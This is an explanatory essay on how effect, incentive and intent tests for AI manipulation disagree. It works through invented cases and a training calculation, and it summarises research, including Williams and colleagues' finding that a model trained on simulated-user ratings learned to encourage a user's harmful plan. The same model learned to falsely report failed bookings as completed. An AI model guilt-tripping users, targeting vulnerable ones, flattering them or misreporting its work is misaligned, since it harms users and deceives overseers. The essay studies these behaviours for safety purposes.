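# When effect, incentive and intent tests for AI manipulation disagree

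## The three criteria and the four cases that divide them

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion as a way of influencing people. Someone who persuades rationally offers facts and arguments and lets the other person weigh them. Someone who coerces takes away the other person's acceptable options without interfering with her reasoning. A manipulator does interfere with her reasoning. She still chooses, but something besides good reasons shapes how she decides.

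The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) uses an example from an older book on informed consent to distinguish persuasion, coercion and manipulation. A doctor wants a patient to take a drug he needs. If she explains what the drug does and he agrees to take it, she has persuaded him. If she threatens to lock him in a ward until he swallows it, she has coerced him. Suppose instead that she lets him see how upset she will be if he refuses, and he takes the drug to stay on good terms with her, though he is still unconvinced. The book classifies this as manipulation.

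Not everything in the middle ground is manipulation. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, repeats a standard counterexample: dressing up for a job interview is neither an argument nor a threat, but hardly anyone would call it manipulative. Philosophers have tried to define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, or that works by trickery or pressure, and some now doubt that any definition will fit every case. AI researchers often use "persuasion" for any influence that a person could in principle resist, including manipulation, so "rational persuasion" is the safer name for the kind that works by reasons. Most of them treat deception, which means causing false beliefs on purpose, as a special case of manipulation.

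### Three ways to judge an influence

Someone deciding whether an AI system manipulated a user can apply any of three criteria: how the influence affected the user, what incentive there was for it, or what the influencer intended.

Influence is manipulative under the effect criterion if it leaves the person's beliefs, decisions, reasoning or welfare worse than a stated baseline. It is manipulative under the incentive criterion if it occurs because changing the person is rewarded in the system's training or profits its operator, the business that puts the system into a product. It is manipulative under the intent criterion if the influencer aims to change the person and chooses the means without due regard for the person's reasoning. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) divides the subject in nearly the same way, into harm, incentives and intent,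 and adds covertness as a fourth heading.

What each criterion counts as manipulation depends heavily on one phrase in it. In the effect criterion, the phrase is "a stated baseline", the situation with which one compares the influence. Using the person as she was before, an obvious choice, makes every lasting change look like damage. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, people change anyway, and many changes are good for them. A news service that keeps its readers informed, for example, alters their beliefs all the time. Other possible baselines are no contact with the system, advice from a neutral adviser, and full disclosure of what the system is doing.

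The word "because" matters in the incentive criterion, since an incentive alone does not show that any manipulation took place. A system may stand to gain from changing people but never do it, for lack of data or ability. In the intent criterion, "without due regard" covers more than malice. The philosopher Marcia Baron argued that a manipulator need only aim to get her way and be reckless about how she does it. She does not have to want to mislead anyone, or even be aware of her aim.

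In ordinary life the three criteria mostly agree. A swindler who talks a widower into buying a worthless bond has planned the talk and earns money by it, and the widower loses his savings. The swindler plans the talk to make money, and that money comes from the widower's savings, so anyone who can establish one of these facts has a fair idea of the other two. This may be why ordinary speech uses the single word "manipulation" for all three.

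### Why AI separates them

Training is the main reason. In reinforcement learning, a common way to train AI systems, the developer scores many of the system's outputs and adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If longer conversations score higher, and making people feel guilty lengthens conversations, then the system will tend to make people feel guilty more often, even if nobody thought of using guilt.

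Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives a simplified hypothetical. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, and measures interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, the algorithm shows all sorts of people extremist propaganda alongside advertisements for guns, because both those who like the videos and those who find them repulsive keep watching. The engineer did not foresee this. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports the same mechanism in experiments where language models learned manipulative replies from simulated users' approval. Models can also pick up manipulative habits without any such reward, because novels and web pages are full of people manipulating one another, and a model that learns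 to imitate text may learn that as well.

A system trained in this way may or may not have a represented aim of keeping its users. A represented aim is a goal that the system encodes internally and uses to choose between actions. Training can also leave a habit that produces the same words without such a goal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates the criterion used in training, the instruction given in deployment and the objective that best describes what the deployed system does, and warns that training a system with reward does not show that it maximises that reward in use. A swindler has the motive, makes the plan and takes the profit himself. With an AI system, the developer may have set the reward, the operator may collect the money and a user may have given the instruction, and whether the system has an aim of its own is a separate question.

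AI systems also differ from human persuaders in scale. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, report that ChatGPT alone had 700 million weekly users, up from 200 million a year earlier. A pushy salesman affects the customers he meets, while a turn of phrase that one system has picked up reaches everyone who talks to it. An effect too slight to notice in a single conversation can be large in total, or it can do nothing to most people and considerable harm to a few. Scale also helps investigators, who can compare thousands of conversations and detect an influence that no individual user could have proved.

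### Outcome harm, process harm and covertness

"Worse off" covers two kinds of damage, which El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues distinguish in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). Outcome harm is damage to what the person ends up believing, choosing or having. Process harm is damage to how the person reasons, whatever the result. It is often what the philosopher Robert Noggle calls a faulty mental state: a false belief, an emotion that does not fit the situation, or attention fixed on the wrong thing.

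Influence can lead to a bad outcome without tampering with someone's reasoning, and it can tamper with their reasoning without leading to a bad outcome. In an example from El-Sayed and colleagues, an AI system gives someone good reasons to eat more healthily, and she later develops an eating disorder. The outcome is bad, but nobody has tampered with her reasoning. Conversely, a made-up statistic might frighten a smoker into quitting, which would improve his health but leave him with a false belief.

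*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) states that manipulation always involves process harm and only sometimes outcome harm. This follows from the paper's definition of manipulation as deliberately getting around a person's capacity to reason, not from an experiment. The paper builds on a 2024 working definition, which several of the same researchers helped write and which did not include the word "deliberately". It required only that an output be likely to influence people by exploiting their biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decisions. A system with no aims could therefore meet the 2024 definition but arguably not the 2026 one.

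Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware that they are being influenced, or of how or for what purpose. An influential account by Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum defines manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk asks whether what has to be hidden is the intended result, the psychological mechanism, or the way the influence came about. On the last reading, any unlabelled AI-written text would count as manipulative. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of emotional manipulation by chatbots, emphasises the hidden objective, meaning that the system is optimising for something the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

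Requiring covertness would exclude manipulation that is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a teenager who nags for a new phone, whose parents know exactly what is going on. It therefore seems better to treat covertness as a fact that can matter under any of the three criteria than as a separate criterion. Covertness makes damage more likely because people cannot correct for an influence they do not notice, and an effort to hide a purpose is presumably a sign that the influencer has one.

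### What a verdict is about

People who disagree about a case are sometimes answering different questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates the identification question (is this influence manipulation?) from the evaluation question (is it wrong, and why?). Its example is an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where she has hidden a bomb. This is manipulation, but few people would say he should not have done it. On one common view, manipulation always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is even typically bad, since so much of the tact that social life depends on would count as manipulation.

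A third question, for anyone building an AI safeguard, is whether it should stop the influence. A safeguard might be a filter on outputs, a monitor that flags conversations, or a rule that the developer applies in training. It has to treat whole classes of messages alike, often with little information, so it can let through influence it should stop (a miss) or stop influence it should allow (a false alarm). The answer therefore depends partly on how bad each kind of error would be, which has no bearing on whether a given message was manipulation.

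In 2021, Zachary Kenton and other AI safety researchers chose a broad definition of manipulation, arguing that the more it covers, the safer the resulting system, though they conceded that it might be too broad. Klenk objects that such a definition blurs what manipulation is and places too many requirements on designers. Both have a point, since a broad definition may be justified in a filter that errs on the side of caution but would be unfair in an accusation against a person or a company.

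A verdict also has to specify what is being judged. Klenk imagines a digital health assistant that looks through a user's recent purchases and tells him, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal". The verdict could be about this message alone, about the assistant's general behaviour (for instance, whether it shames everybody or only those on whom shame works), or about the developer, who may have rewarded shaming on purpose or merely failed to check for it. The answers can differ, and so can the evidence needed, since a single message seldom reveals what the developer rewarded in training. In the Instagram example, Cardiff University identifies the algorithm as the manipulator but still holds the company responsible for taking precautions before release.

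### The four cases

According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), current frameworks cannot yet reliably distinguish between beneficial support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation in AI agents. Simple invented cases help because we can stipulate facts that are hard to establish about a real system, such as whether it has an aim. Each of the four cases below is designed to count as manipulative under at least one criterion and as not manipulative under at least one other.

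The engagement assistant is a chat companion whose developer trained it to keep conversations long. In training, it picked up the habit of telling users who say goodbye that they always leave so soon, and the average user stays ten minutes longer than she meant to. The assistant has no represented aim of keeping her, and nobody at the company planned the habit or knows about it. Real chatbots also make guilt appeals when people try to leave, but an article from Toronto Metropolitan University (2026) calls that tactic deliberate, unlike the habit in this case.

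In the nudge case, a woman tells a health assistant that the flu injection would give her the flu, which is false because the injected vaccine contains no live virus. The assistant has the represented aim of bringing her to the true belief. It could explain the biology, but it predicts that other people's example will persuade her more, so it tells her, truthfully, that most nurses at her local hospital have the injection every year. She comes to believe the truth and is no worse off in health or money, but she does not realise that the assistant chose the remark for its persuasive effect. The assistant gets no reward in training for changing her mind, and its operator gains nothing from it.

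In the case of the motivational push, a man tells an AI fitness coach on Sunday evening to use guilt on the mornings when he wants to skip his run, knowing that he can switch this off with one word. On Thursday it rains, and the coach tells him that he is breaking the promise he made to his daughter. He runs, feeling rotten for roughly the first kilometre. The coach has the represented aim of getting him out of the door, and its developer trained it to raise the number of completed workouts. El-Sayed and colleagues note that people willingly seek out persuasive techniques in coaching and weight management.

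The sales agent works for an online shop. Bengio and colleagues report that many companies have begun to use such agents or to place sponsored content in AI chats. Its developer trained it on completed sales, and the shop earns a margin on each one. The agent has the represented aim of closing the sale with whatever line it expects to work. When a buyer hesitates over a washing machine, the agent flatters her taste and shows a countdown to the end of an offer, which really does end at midnight. She buys the machine, and it suits her better and costs her less over its lifetime than the one she would have chosen alone. If a worse machine had earned the shop more, the agent would have sold her that one with the same lines.

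## Turning each criterion into a test

In the four cases, the facts are given. Someone investigating a real system has transcripts, perhaps a training record, and perhaps the chance to run the system again under altered conditions. To apply a criterion to this evidence, they need a procedure, and each procedure requires a choice that the criterion doesn't settle. Two careful investigators can choose differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same message.

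### Testing for effect

To test for effect, an investigator decides what kind of harm to look for, picks a baseline, and estimates how much worse off the person is than she would have been in the baseline situation.

Loss of welfare is the simplest harm to define. Carroll and colleagues quote a definition by Jonathan Richens and others, under which an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off on balance without it. An investigator who adopts this definition can ignore how the person reasoned and look at her money, health or time. Accuracy of belief is easier to measure, since the investigator can quiz people before and after a conversation and count the answers that got worse. But influence can also work through emotion or attention without making beliefs less accurate, as when a user stays ten minutes longer out of guilt. To detect this kind of influence, the investigator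 has to look for faulty mental states.

The philosopher Anne Barnhill based a definition of manipulation on this kind of fault. She defines manipulating someone as directly influencing her beliefs, desires or emotions so that they fall short of the ideals for them, in a way that is typically against her self-interest or probably against it in the present situation. "Directly" excludes changing someone's mind by changing her circumstances, as an employer does by raising her pay. "Typically" allows for cases where the person happens to benefit. The smoker who quits because of a made-up statistic is better off, but believing made-up statistics is usually against people's interests, so he can still count as manipulated.

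Klenk (2022), in *(Online) Manipulation*, retells one of Barnhill's examples. Janice has booked a holiday in New York, which her father Mike thinks is too dangerous. He tells her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear, and she cancels out of guilt. To test for a loss of welfare, an investigator would have to work out whether Janice would have enjoyed the trip and come home safely. Testing for a faulty mental state would mean working out how guilty a daughter should feel about worrying her parents, and Mike thinks extreme guilt is appropriate. Philosophers disagree about whether to judge this by the influencer's own standards or by objective ones, which matters for the nudge case.

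The choice of baseline can matter even more than the choice of harm. Suppose a chatbot steers a saver into a pension fund that charges 1% a year. Without the chatbot she would have stayed in a fund charging 1.5%, but a neutral adviser would have found her one charging 0.3%. The chatbot has saved her half a percentage point a year compared with no contact, but cost her 0.7 points compared with the adviser.

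More data would not show which comparison is right. Carroll and colleagues call the problem value-laden and illustrate it with recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a platform shows. Some researchers compare changes in users' preferences with the "natural shifts" that would have happened without the recommender. But those shifts might have made people more left-wing, more right-wing or more polarised, so treating them as neutral is a political position. "Without the recommender" could also mean random recommendations, posts in chronological order, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all.

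One way to address this is to ask users. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month. A platform could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. Such a baseline works well for the engagement assistant, whose user stays longer than she meant to. It works less well for slow influence, because the shift in a person's preferences may itself lead them to approve of it. Platforms also have a financial interest in ignoring some of the answers.

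Other researchers avoid the question of harm by counting all intentional influence as manipulative. This goes too far, as Carroll and colleagues argue. A system that picks the order of maths exercises would count as manipulative because it is meant to change what pupils believe, even though it would be useless if it didn't.

Even with a good baseline, an effect test cannot distinguish manipulation from an honest mistake. A chatbot that repeats an outdated drug dose leaves the user worse off in belief and possibly in health, but hardly anyone would call that manipulation. The test also misses attempts that fail. Klenk raises a similar complaint against the view that manipulation is hidden influence. If a car salesman appeals to a buyer's pride and the buyer notices, that view implies there was no manipulation, although the salesman did exactly what he would have done with a more gullible buyer.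 Klenk thinks that whether an act is manipulative should depend on something about the manipulator. The same objection applies to effect tests. If a scare story takes in half the people who hear it, the same words count as manipulation for that half and not for the rest. A defender can reply that being manipulated is different from acting manipulatively, and that an effect test measures only the former. That seems right, but the investigator then needs another test for what the system did.

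### Testing for incentive

An investigator can look for an incentive without studying any users. The usual tool is a causal influence diagram, which shows what a system's choices affect and what its training rewards. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) draw one in *Agent Incentives* for a system that recommends posts. Its nodes are the system's choice of posts, the user's opinions, and her clicks, which are the reward. Arrows show that the posts affect her opinions and that both affect her clicks. The designers want posts that suit the user's interests, not polarising posts that make her click more predictably.

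The system has what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental control incentive over the user's opinions if influencing those opinions matters to its reward, apart from everything else that its choice affects. To find out, one keeps the post she actually sees and imagines her with the opinions that a different post would have given her. Suppose she clicks on today's post with a probability of 0.3, but would click on the same post with a probability of 0.5 if an angrier post had already worked on her opinions. The post has not changed, so the difference of 0.2 comes entirely from the change in her. In symbols, the system has an incentive to control a variable *X* if, for some alternative decision *d*,

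E[*U* with *X* set to *X*(*d*)] ≠ E[*U*]

where *U* is the reward, E is its expected value given what the system has observed, and *X*(*d*) is the value that *X* would have had after decision *d*. The inequality has to hold for every optimal policy, meaning every way of choosing that earns the most reward possible.

You can rule out an incentive without calculating this. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows an incentive to control *X* exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through *X* to the reward. Without such a chain, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. When a chain exists, some set of numbers would produce an incentive, but the diagram cannot show whether the actual numbers do or how strong the incentive is. For the engagement assistant, the chain runs from its words to the user's guilt, then to the length of the conversation, and then to the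 reward.

The diagram also suggests a repair, which Everitt and colleagues propose. They would reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, instead of the clicks she makes. The system then gets no reward for changing her opinions, but it is still rewarded for showing her things she likes. This works only if the separate model predicts what she would have clicked on had she not been influenced by the posts she has read since.

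To draw a diagram, the investigator must decide what the nodes are. If "the user's state of mind" is a single node, a clear explanation and flattery reach the reward by the same path. Splitting that node into beliefs, moods and preferences helps, but Carroll and colleagues warn that people have no clean way to separate these, and that an AI system may represent the world in an entirely different way. The investigator must also decide whose reward to put at the end of the chain. A system's training may not reward long conversations, while its operator still profits from them by selling advertising by the minute.

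The diagram's main weakness is that it shows incentives almost everywhere. Any assistant whose users rate its answers can get higher ratings by changing those users, even if only by informing them. A system also might not act on an incentive it has, because its training may have settled on another strategy that scores nearly as well. Carroll and colleagues point out that a recommender cannot get anyone addicted in a single step, so a system that optimises over many steps has more opportunity to manipulate. A system can also behave manipulatively without an incentive, through imitation or, very rarely, by chance.

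The incentive criterion therefore requires more than a chain of arrows, since the influence has to occur because of the reward. The philosophers Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson have a condition that supplies this connection. They wanted an account of manipulation that does not require intentions, so that it could cover algorithms. Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses people's rational decision-making, a natural candidate, would cover too much. In their paper "Manipulative Machines", a streak of mud frightens a woman called Jane, and nobody thinks that the mud has manipulated her. In their article for Cardiff University, a man called Daniel, three months sober after leaving a relationship built on drinking, sees a stranger who looks like his former partner and is overcome by the desire to get drunk. The stranger has not manipulated him either.

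To exclude such cases, Pepp and her co-authors add the selection condition: the behaviour must occur partly because it tends to have this kind of influence. The mud isn't there because it frightens people, and Daniel's reaction to the stranger's face doesn't explain why it looks as it does. But the Instagram algorithm in their main example shows propaganda partly because propaganda keeps people watching longer than they would rationally have chosen to. Similarly, a common explanation for the eyespots on moths' wings is that they startle birds, although moths don't plan this effect.

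Someone with access to the training process can check the selection condition by experiment. For the engagement assistant, the developer could train a second copy on the same text without rewarding long conversations, then count the guilt appeals each copy makes. If the original makes far more, the reward explains at least part of the habit. If both make equally many, the assistant probably picked the habit up from novels and web pages. Selection can also happen outside training. Carroll and colleagues note that a company that repeatedly retrains and adjusts a system may end up favouring whatever raises its profits, even if each round of training rewards only short-term results. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, makes a related point about subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The design functions to keep customers locked in, which explains why it exists even if no individual intended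 it.

The selection condition has three problems. "Partly" sets no threshold, so it is unclear whether a habit counts if the reward accounts for a tenth of its frequency. Outsiders can rarely run the experiment, because companies keep their systems private. The condition also does not separate good influence from bad. An AI tutor that a developer trains on pupils' exam results will explain fractions clearly because clear explanations change pupils, so an incentive test that uses only the selection condition would count the tutor as manipulative. Pepp and her co-authors avoid this result by keeping the requirement that the influence bypasses rational decision-making, so their full account combines an effect with an incentive.

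### Testing for intent

The intent criterion requires an aim to change the person and a lack of due regard for her reasoning. These need separate tests.

Computer scientists usually define an aim by what the agent would have done if things had been different. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention this way. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. The full definition assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it weighs each possible result by how probable and how good it thinks that result is. It also requires that the agent had an alternative and judged no other action better.

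Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, starts from criminal law. As Carroll and colleagues summarise his basic definition, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Ashton also adopts the legal principle that intent does not require success. An English court can convict someone of attempted murder even if the victim was already dead, because it judges the attempt by the facts as the accused believed them to be. Likewise, an assistant that tries to frighten a user with a story the user already knows is false would still intend to frighten her. An intent test can therefore catch failed attempts that an effect test misses.

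Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, find a flaw in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intent. They imagine a recommender that shows addictive videos to maximise viewing time. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which gives the recommender its highest score, although it cannot make her fall asleep. The older definition implies that the recommender intends her to "watch" only when she is asleep, because that is the best possible outcome, when in fact it intends her to watch only when she is awake.

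Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good for the agent. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would not light the fire if the money were certain to arrive anyway. He would still light it if the car were certain to burn anyway, so he does not intend to destroy the car. An agent may also need several reasons together to act. Alice gives to charity to help people, impress her friends and save tax, and would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. All three are part of her intention, but the newsletter that comes with the donation is not.

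The investigator has to choose whether foreseen side effects count as intended. Lawyers distinguish direct intent, which covers only what the agent wants, from oblique intent, which also covers side effects that the agent knows are almost certain. Ward and colleagues define direct intent. The choice matters for a system that writes alarming headlines to attract clicks. If fear is what makes people click, the fear is a means and the system intends it. Fear that lingers for the rest of the day is only a side effect, so direct intent doesn't cover it.

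These definitions refer to an agent's beliefs and preferences, which investigators can rarely observe directly in AI systems. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version based only on behaviour, which checks whether the system acts differently when the outcome is already guaranteed. They told GPT-4, a language model made by OpenAI, to get a user to say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already included "banana", it simply agreed that a banana was a good choice. When the user suggested an apple, it went back to hinting. The difference between the last two replies is evidence that GPT-4 was aiming at "banana" and not just at any fruit.

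An investigator can also leave the outcome open and change how the influence works. Zachary Kenton and other researchers define an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world in a different way. To apply this to the nudge, the investigator could tell the health assistant that the woman distrusts nurses but admires her sister, who has the injection every year. If the assistant stops mentioning nurses and mentions the sister instead, it is choosing its remarks for their effect on her belief. The engagement assistant should react differently from a system with an aim. If it kept telling users that they always leave so soon, even after learning that they had already decided to stay or that the remark made them leave faster, the remark would be a habit triggered by the word "goodbye".

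A video-game experiment by other researchers, which Ward and colleagues reinterpret, shows why knowing what a system was rewarded for is not enough to determine what it intends. The researchers trained a system to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin directly in front of the system instead, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Its training had rewarded it for collecting coins, but by this test it did not intend to collect them. A system trained with the coin in different positions did change course to get it.

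The behavioural test can also misfire. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, an explosive, it translated them. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Read naively, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, since it stopped once that outcome was guaranteed. The added sentence was meant to change one fact about the situation, but more likely it changed how GPT-4 treated the whole request, by drawing attention to the subject of the text or making harmlessness weigh more heavily. An investigator who tells an assistant that a user has decided to stay runs the same risk. Ward and colleagues also concede that it is infeasible to check every combination of reasons that might have moved a system. The test is most reliable for a system that adapts well to every change in its situation, and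 adapts only when it gains by doing so. Language models meet this description only approximately.

Ward and colleagues also proved that an agent can intend an outcome only if a chain of arrows runs from its decision through the outcome to its utility. Everitt and colleagues found the same condition for incentives. A system can still have intent without an incentive, because the utility in the incentive diagram is what training or the operator rewards, while the utility in the intent diagram is what the system itself is trying to achieve. In the nudge case, the health assistant has the goal of correcting the woman's belief, but nobody rewarded it for changing her mind.

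*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) rejects the objection that a machine cannot intend anything because it has no mind. It argues that courts have never needed to look inside minds, since they infer intent from conduct and convict companies, which have no minds. In a famous American contract case, a man who claimed that he had agreed to sell his farm as a joke had to go through with the sale, because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed that he meant it. This supports inferring AI systems' intent from their behaviour. But a court that attributes intent to a system in order to decide who pays has not shown that the system has a represented aim, and the intent test for manipulation depends on whether it has one.

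### Testing for due regard

On Baron's account, a manipulator aims to change another person's mind and has insufficient concern for that person as someone who makes their own decisions. The second condition is needed because teachers and doctors aim to change people's minds every day. An investigator who uses this account must decide how much concern is sufficient, and the law on recklessness gives only limited help. Ashton quotes the American Model Penal Code, under which a reckless person consciously disregards a "substantial and unjustifiable risk". How substantial the risk must be depends on the harm, since a 0.5% chance of killing someone is more serious than a 0.5% chance of breaking a window. It should also depend on how often the system acts. If each conversation carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of seriously misleading a user, the chance of seriously misleading at least one user in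 a thousand separate conversations is about 63%.

In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk proposes that someone acts manipulatively if she aims for another person to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether her method reveals any reasons he may have for it. She need not wish him harm or want to mislead him. It is enough that she would have used the same method even if it had shown him no reasons. Klenk does not ask how much concern for revealing reasons a person must have. By his standard, parents who just get a small child to put her coat on are manipulating her, and so are officials who change the default on a form because that works better than explaining. Klenk accepts this because he does not think manipulation is wrong by definition, and suspects it is often permissible.

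Klenk discusses a harder case, taken from the philosopher Moti Gorin, in which a politician wins votes with sound arguments. She does not care whether the arguments are true and uses them only because they work. Klenk counts her as a manipulator, even though her voters get good reasons, because giving them good reasons is not why she chose her method. A transcript could not reveal this motive, so one would have to see what she does when good arguments stop working.

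Klenk suggests comparing the method a system chose with the one it would have chosen in order to reveal reasons. In a similar test, an investigator could have the system choose between two messages that it predicts will be equally persuasive, one that explains the point and one that only plays on a feeling. A system that aims to reveal reasons to the person should prefer the explanation, while an indifferent one should show no consistent preference. The investigator could then make the explanation slightly less persuasive and see how much effectiveness the system will give up to use it. The result depends on what counts as revealing a reason, which Klenk says still needs work. He also sees a risk of classifying too many generative AI systems as manipulative.

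In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk dropped the word "careless" for his view because it suggested laziness rather than scheming. More importantly, he no longer required an influence to come from an aim, only to have the function of affecting people. YouTube's system for choosing the next video has the function of keeping people watching, and revealing reasons plays no part in its choices, so it counts as manipulative whatever its designers intended. On this view, the engagement assistant would be manipulative too. The intent criterion as defined for the four cases still requires an aim, which keeps it distinct from the selection condition but doesn't settle whether trained habits should count as manipulation.

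### The eight possible combinations

Three tests with two possible results each give eight combinations. The table uses a plain version of each test. The effect test compares the outcome with what the person would have done without the influence, or had meant to do. The incentive test checks whether the influence would have occurred if changing the person had brought no reward to the system in training and no benefit to its operator. The intent test requires that the system had a represented aim of changing the person and chose its method for its effectiveness rather than for the reasons the method reveals.

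| Effect | Incentive | Intent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A swindler talks a widower into buying a worthless bond. |
| Yes | Yes | No | The engagement assistant keeps a user ten minutes longer than she meant to stay. |
| Yes | No | Yes | On a spiteful man's instructions, a chatbot plans messages that make his brother doubt his own memory. Nobody earns anything by it. |
| Yes | No | No | A chatbot repeats an outdated drug dose, and the user believes it. |
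| No | Yes | Yes | The sales agent flatters a buyer into choosing a washing machine that suits her better. |
| No | Yes | No | A tutor trained on exam results has learned to explain fractions clearly. |
| No | No | Yes | The health assistant mentions the nurses to correct a false belief; the fitness coach uses guilt because the user asked for it. |
| No | No | No | A chatbot gives the opening hours of a library to someone who asks for them. |

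All three tests agree only on the swindler and the library hours. They disagree on the other six rows, some of which are more puzzling than others. Few people would call the outdated dose or the clear explanation of fractions manipulative, so a "yes" from only the effect test or only the incentive test looks like weak evidence. The spiteful man's chatbot seems plainly manipulative even without any incentive.

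The verdicts in the four cases depend on using the plain versions of the tests. A neutral adviser as the baseline might change the verdict on the sales agent's effect, and Klenk's later view would change the verdict on the engagement assistant's intent. The coach's "no" for incentive is the least secure verdict in the table. Its developer rewarded completed workouts, and a chain of arrows runs from the coach's words through the man's guilt to that reward. The verdict holds only if the coach would have followed the man's instruction to use guilt regardless of what its training rewarded. If the reward had taught it to press harder than he asked, the verdict would be "yes".

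Under that assumption, the nudge and the requested push get the same results on all three tests: no harm, no incentive and a deliberate choice of method. Yet most people would think the two cases differ in important ways. The man chose to have the coach use guilt on him, knows when it is doing so, and can stop it with one word. The woman did not ask for the nudge and does not know why the assistant mentioned the nurses. The tests don't measure these differences, so another criterion is needed to separate the cases, and the man's consent is the obvious candidate.

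## An assistant trained for engagement that has no aim

The engagement assistant keeps its users ten minutes longer than they meant to stay. It learned to do this from a reward for long conversations, but it has no aim of keeping anyone. This can sound contrived, because a remark that successfully plays on guilt just as the user says goodbye looks deliberate. A simple calculation shows how such a remark can become dominant without any thought behind it.

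### How the habit grows

Suppose the assistant has two ways of answering a goodbye. It can wish the user a good evening (the plain line), after which 30% of users keep talking, or remark that the user always leaves so soon (the guilt line), after which 45% do. At first it uses the guilt line, which it picked up from novels, in 2% of its replies. In each round of training, the developer keeps only the replies after which the user kept talking, then adjusts the assistant to use the two lines in the same proportions as in those replies.

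Out of 1,000 replies in the first round, 20 use the guilt line and 9 of those succeed. The other 980 use the plain line and 294 succeed. The guilt line therefore makes up 9 of the 303 successes, or about 3%, and that becomes its share in the next round. Every round multiplies its odds by 0.45/0.30, which is 1.5. If *p* is its share after *n* rounds, then

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (0.02 / 0.98) × 1.5ⁿ

| Rounds of training | Guilt line's share of replies | Users who keep talking |
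|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 30.3% |
| 5 | 13.4% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 54.1% | 38.1% |
| 15 | 89.9% | 43.5% |
| 20 | 98.5% | 44.8% |

The procedure records only whether the user wrote back. It has no model of her guilt, loneliness or plans for the evening. Even a small advantage is enough for the guilt line to spread. If it kept 31% of users talking instead of 45%, it would still appear in more than half of all replies, but after 119 rounds instead of 10.

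Training can also single out vulnerable people through the same arithmetic. Suppose 2% of users are lonely, and the guilt line keeps 90% of them but irritates everyone else, so that only 20% of the others stay. On average it keeps 21.4% of users, fewer than the plain line, so a procedure that treated all users alike would drop it. But a language model's replies depend on what the user has written. If lonely users tend to mention that they live alone, training in effect selects replies to messages containing that cue separately. For those messages, the odds of the guilt line triple every round, and after five rounds it makes up 83% of replies. Among the other users it falls to about 0.3%.

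Real training adjusts billions of numbers inside a network and may produce something more elaborate than a habit. The example shows only that this behaviour doesn't require an aim.

### Why the tests give yes, yes and no

Under the effect test, this is manipulation because the user stays longer than she meant to. Her guilt is arguably a faulty mental state as well, since her leaving does not spoil anyone's evening. Of every 100 users who read the guilt line, 45 stay, but 30 would have stayed after the plain line too. Nobody can tell from a single conversation whether the user is one of the 15 who stay because of the guilt line.

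To apply the incentive test, one can rerun the calculation without the reward. If the procedure kept every reply, whether or not the user went on talking, the guilt line would stay at 2%. With the reward, it reaches 98.5% after 20 rounds, so the reward accounts for 96.5 percentage points, which easily meets the selection condition.

Under the intent test, the assistant is not manipulating users, because it does not choose the guilt line for its effect on them. This would show if users caught on to the guilt line and it kept only 20% of them. A system that aimed to keep users would switch to the plain line as soon as it noticed. The assistant's habit would fade only with further training. The odds of it using the guilt line would fall by a third each round, and after ten rounds the line would still make up more than half of all replies. If the developer had stopped training, the habit would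 not fade at all.

### Training on simulated users

In 2024, Williams and colleagues tested whether something like this happens in real language models. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe, and put it in four kinds of conversation. It acted as a therapist, tried to book tickets with a tool that always failed, advised users who were considering something risky, and answered political questions. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers labelled the best-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth thumbs-down, trained the model on these labels, and repeated the process with the new model.

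The original model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky choices. Within a few rounds of training, it was doing harm. A simulated pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets asked whether she could sell medicine from her pharmacy to buy more tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to keep an eye on the inventory. In the booking conversations, the model learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through, because users gave bad ratings when it admitted an error.

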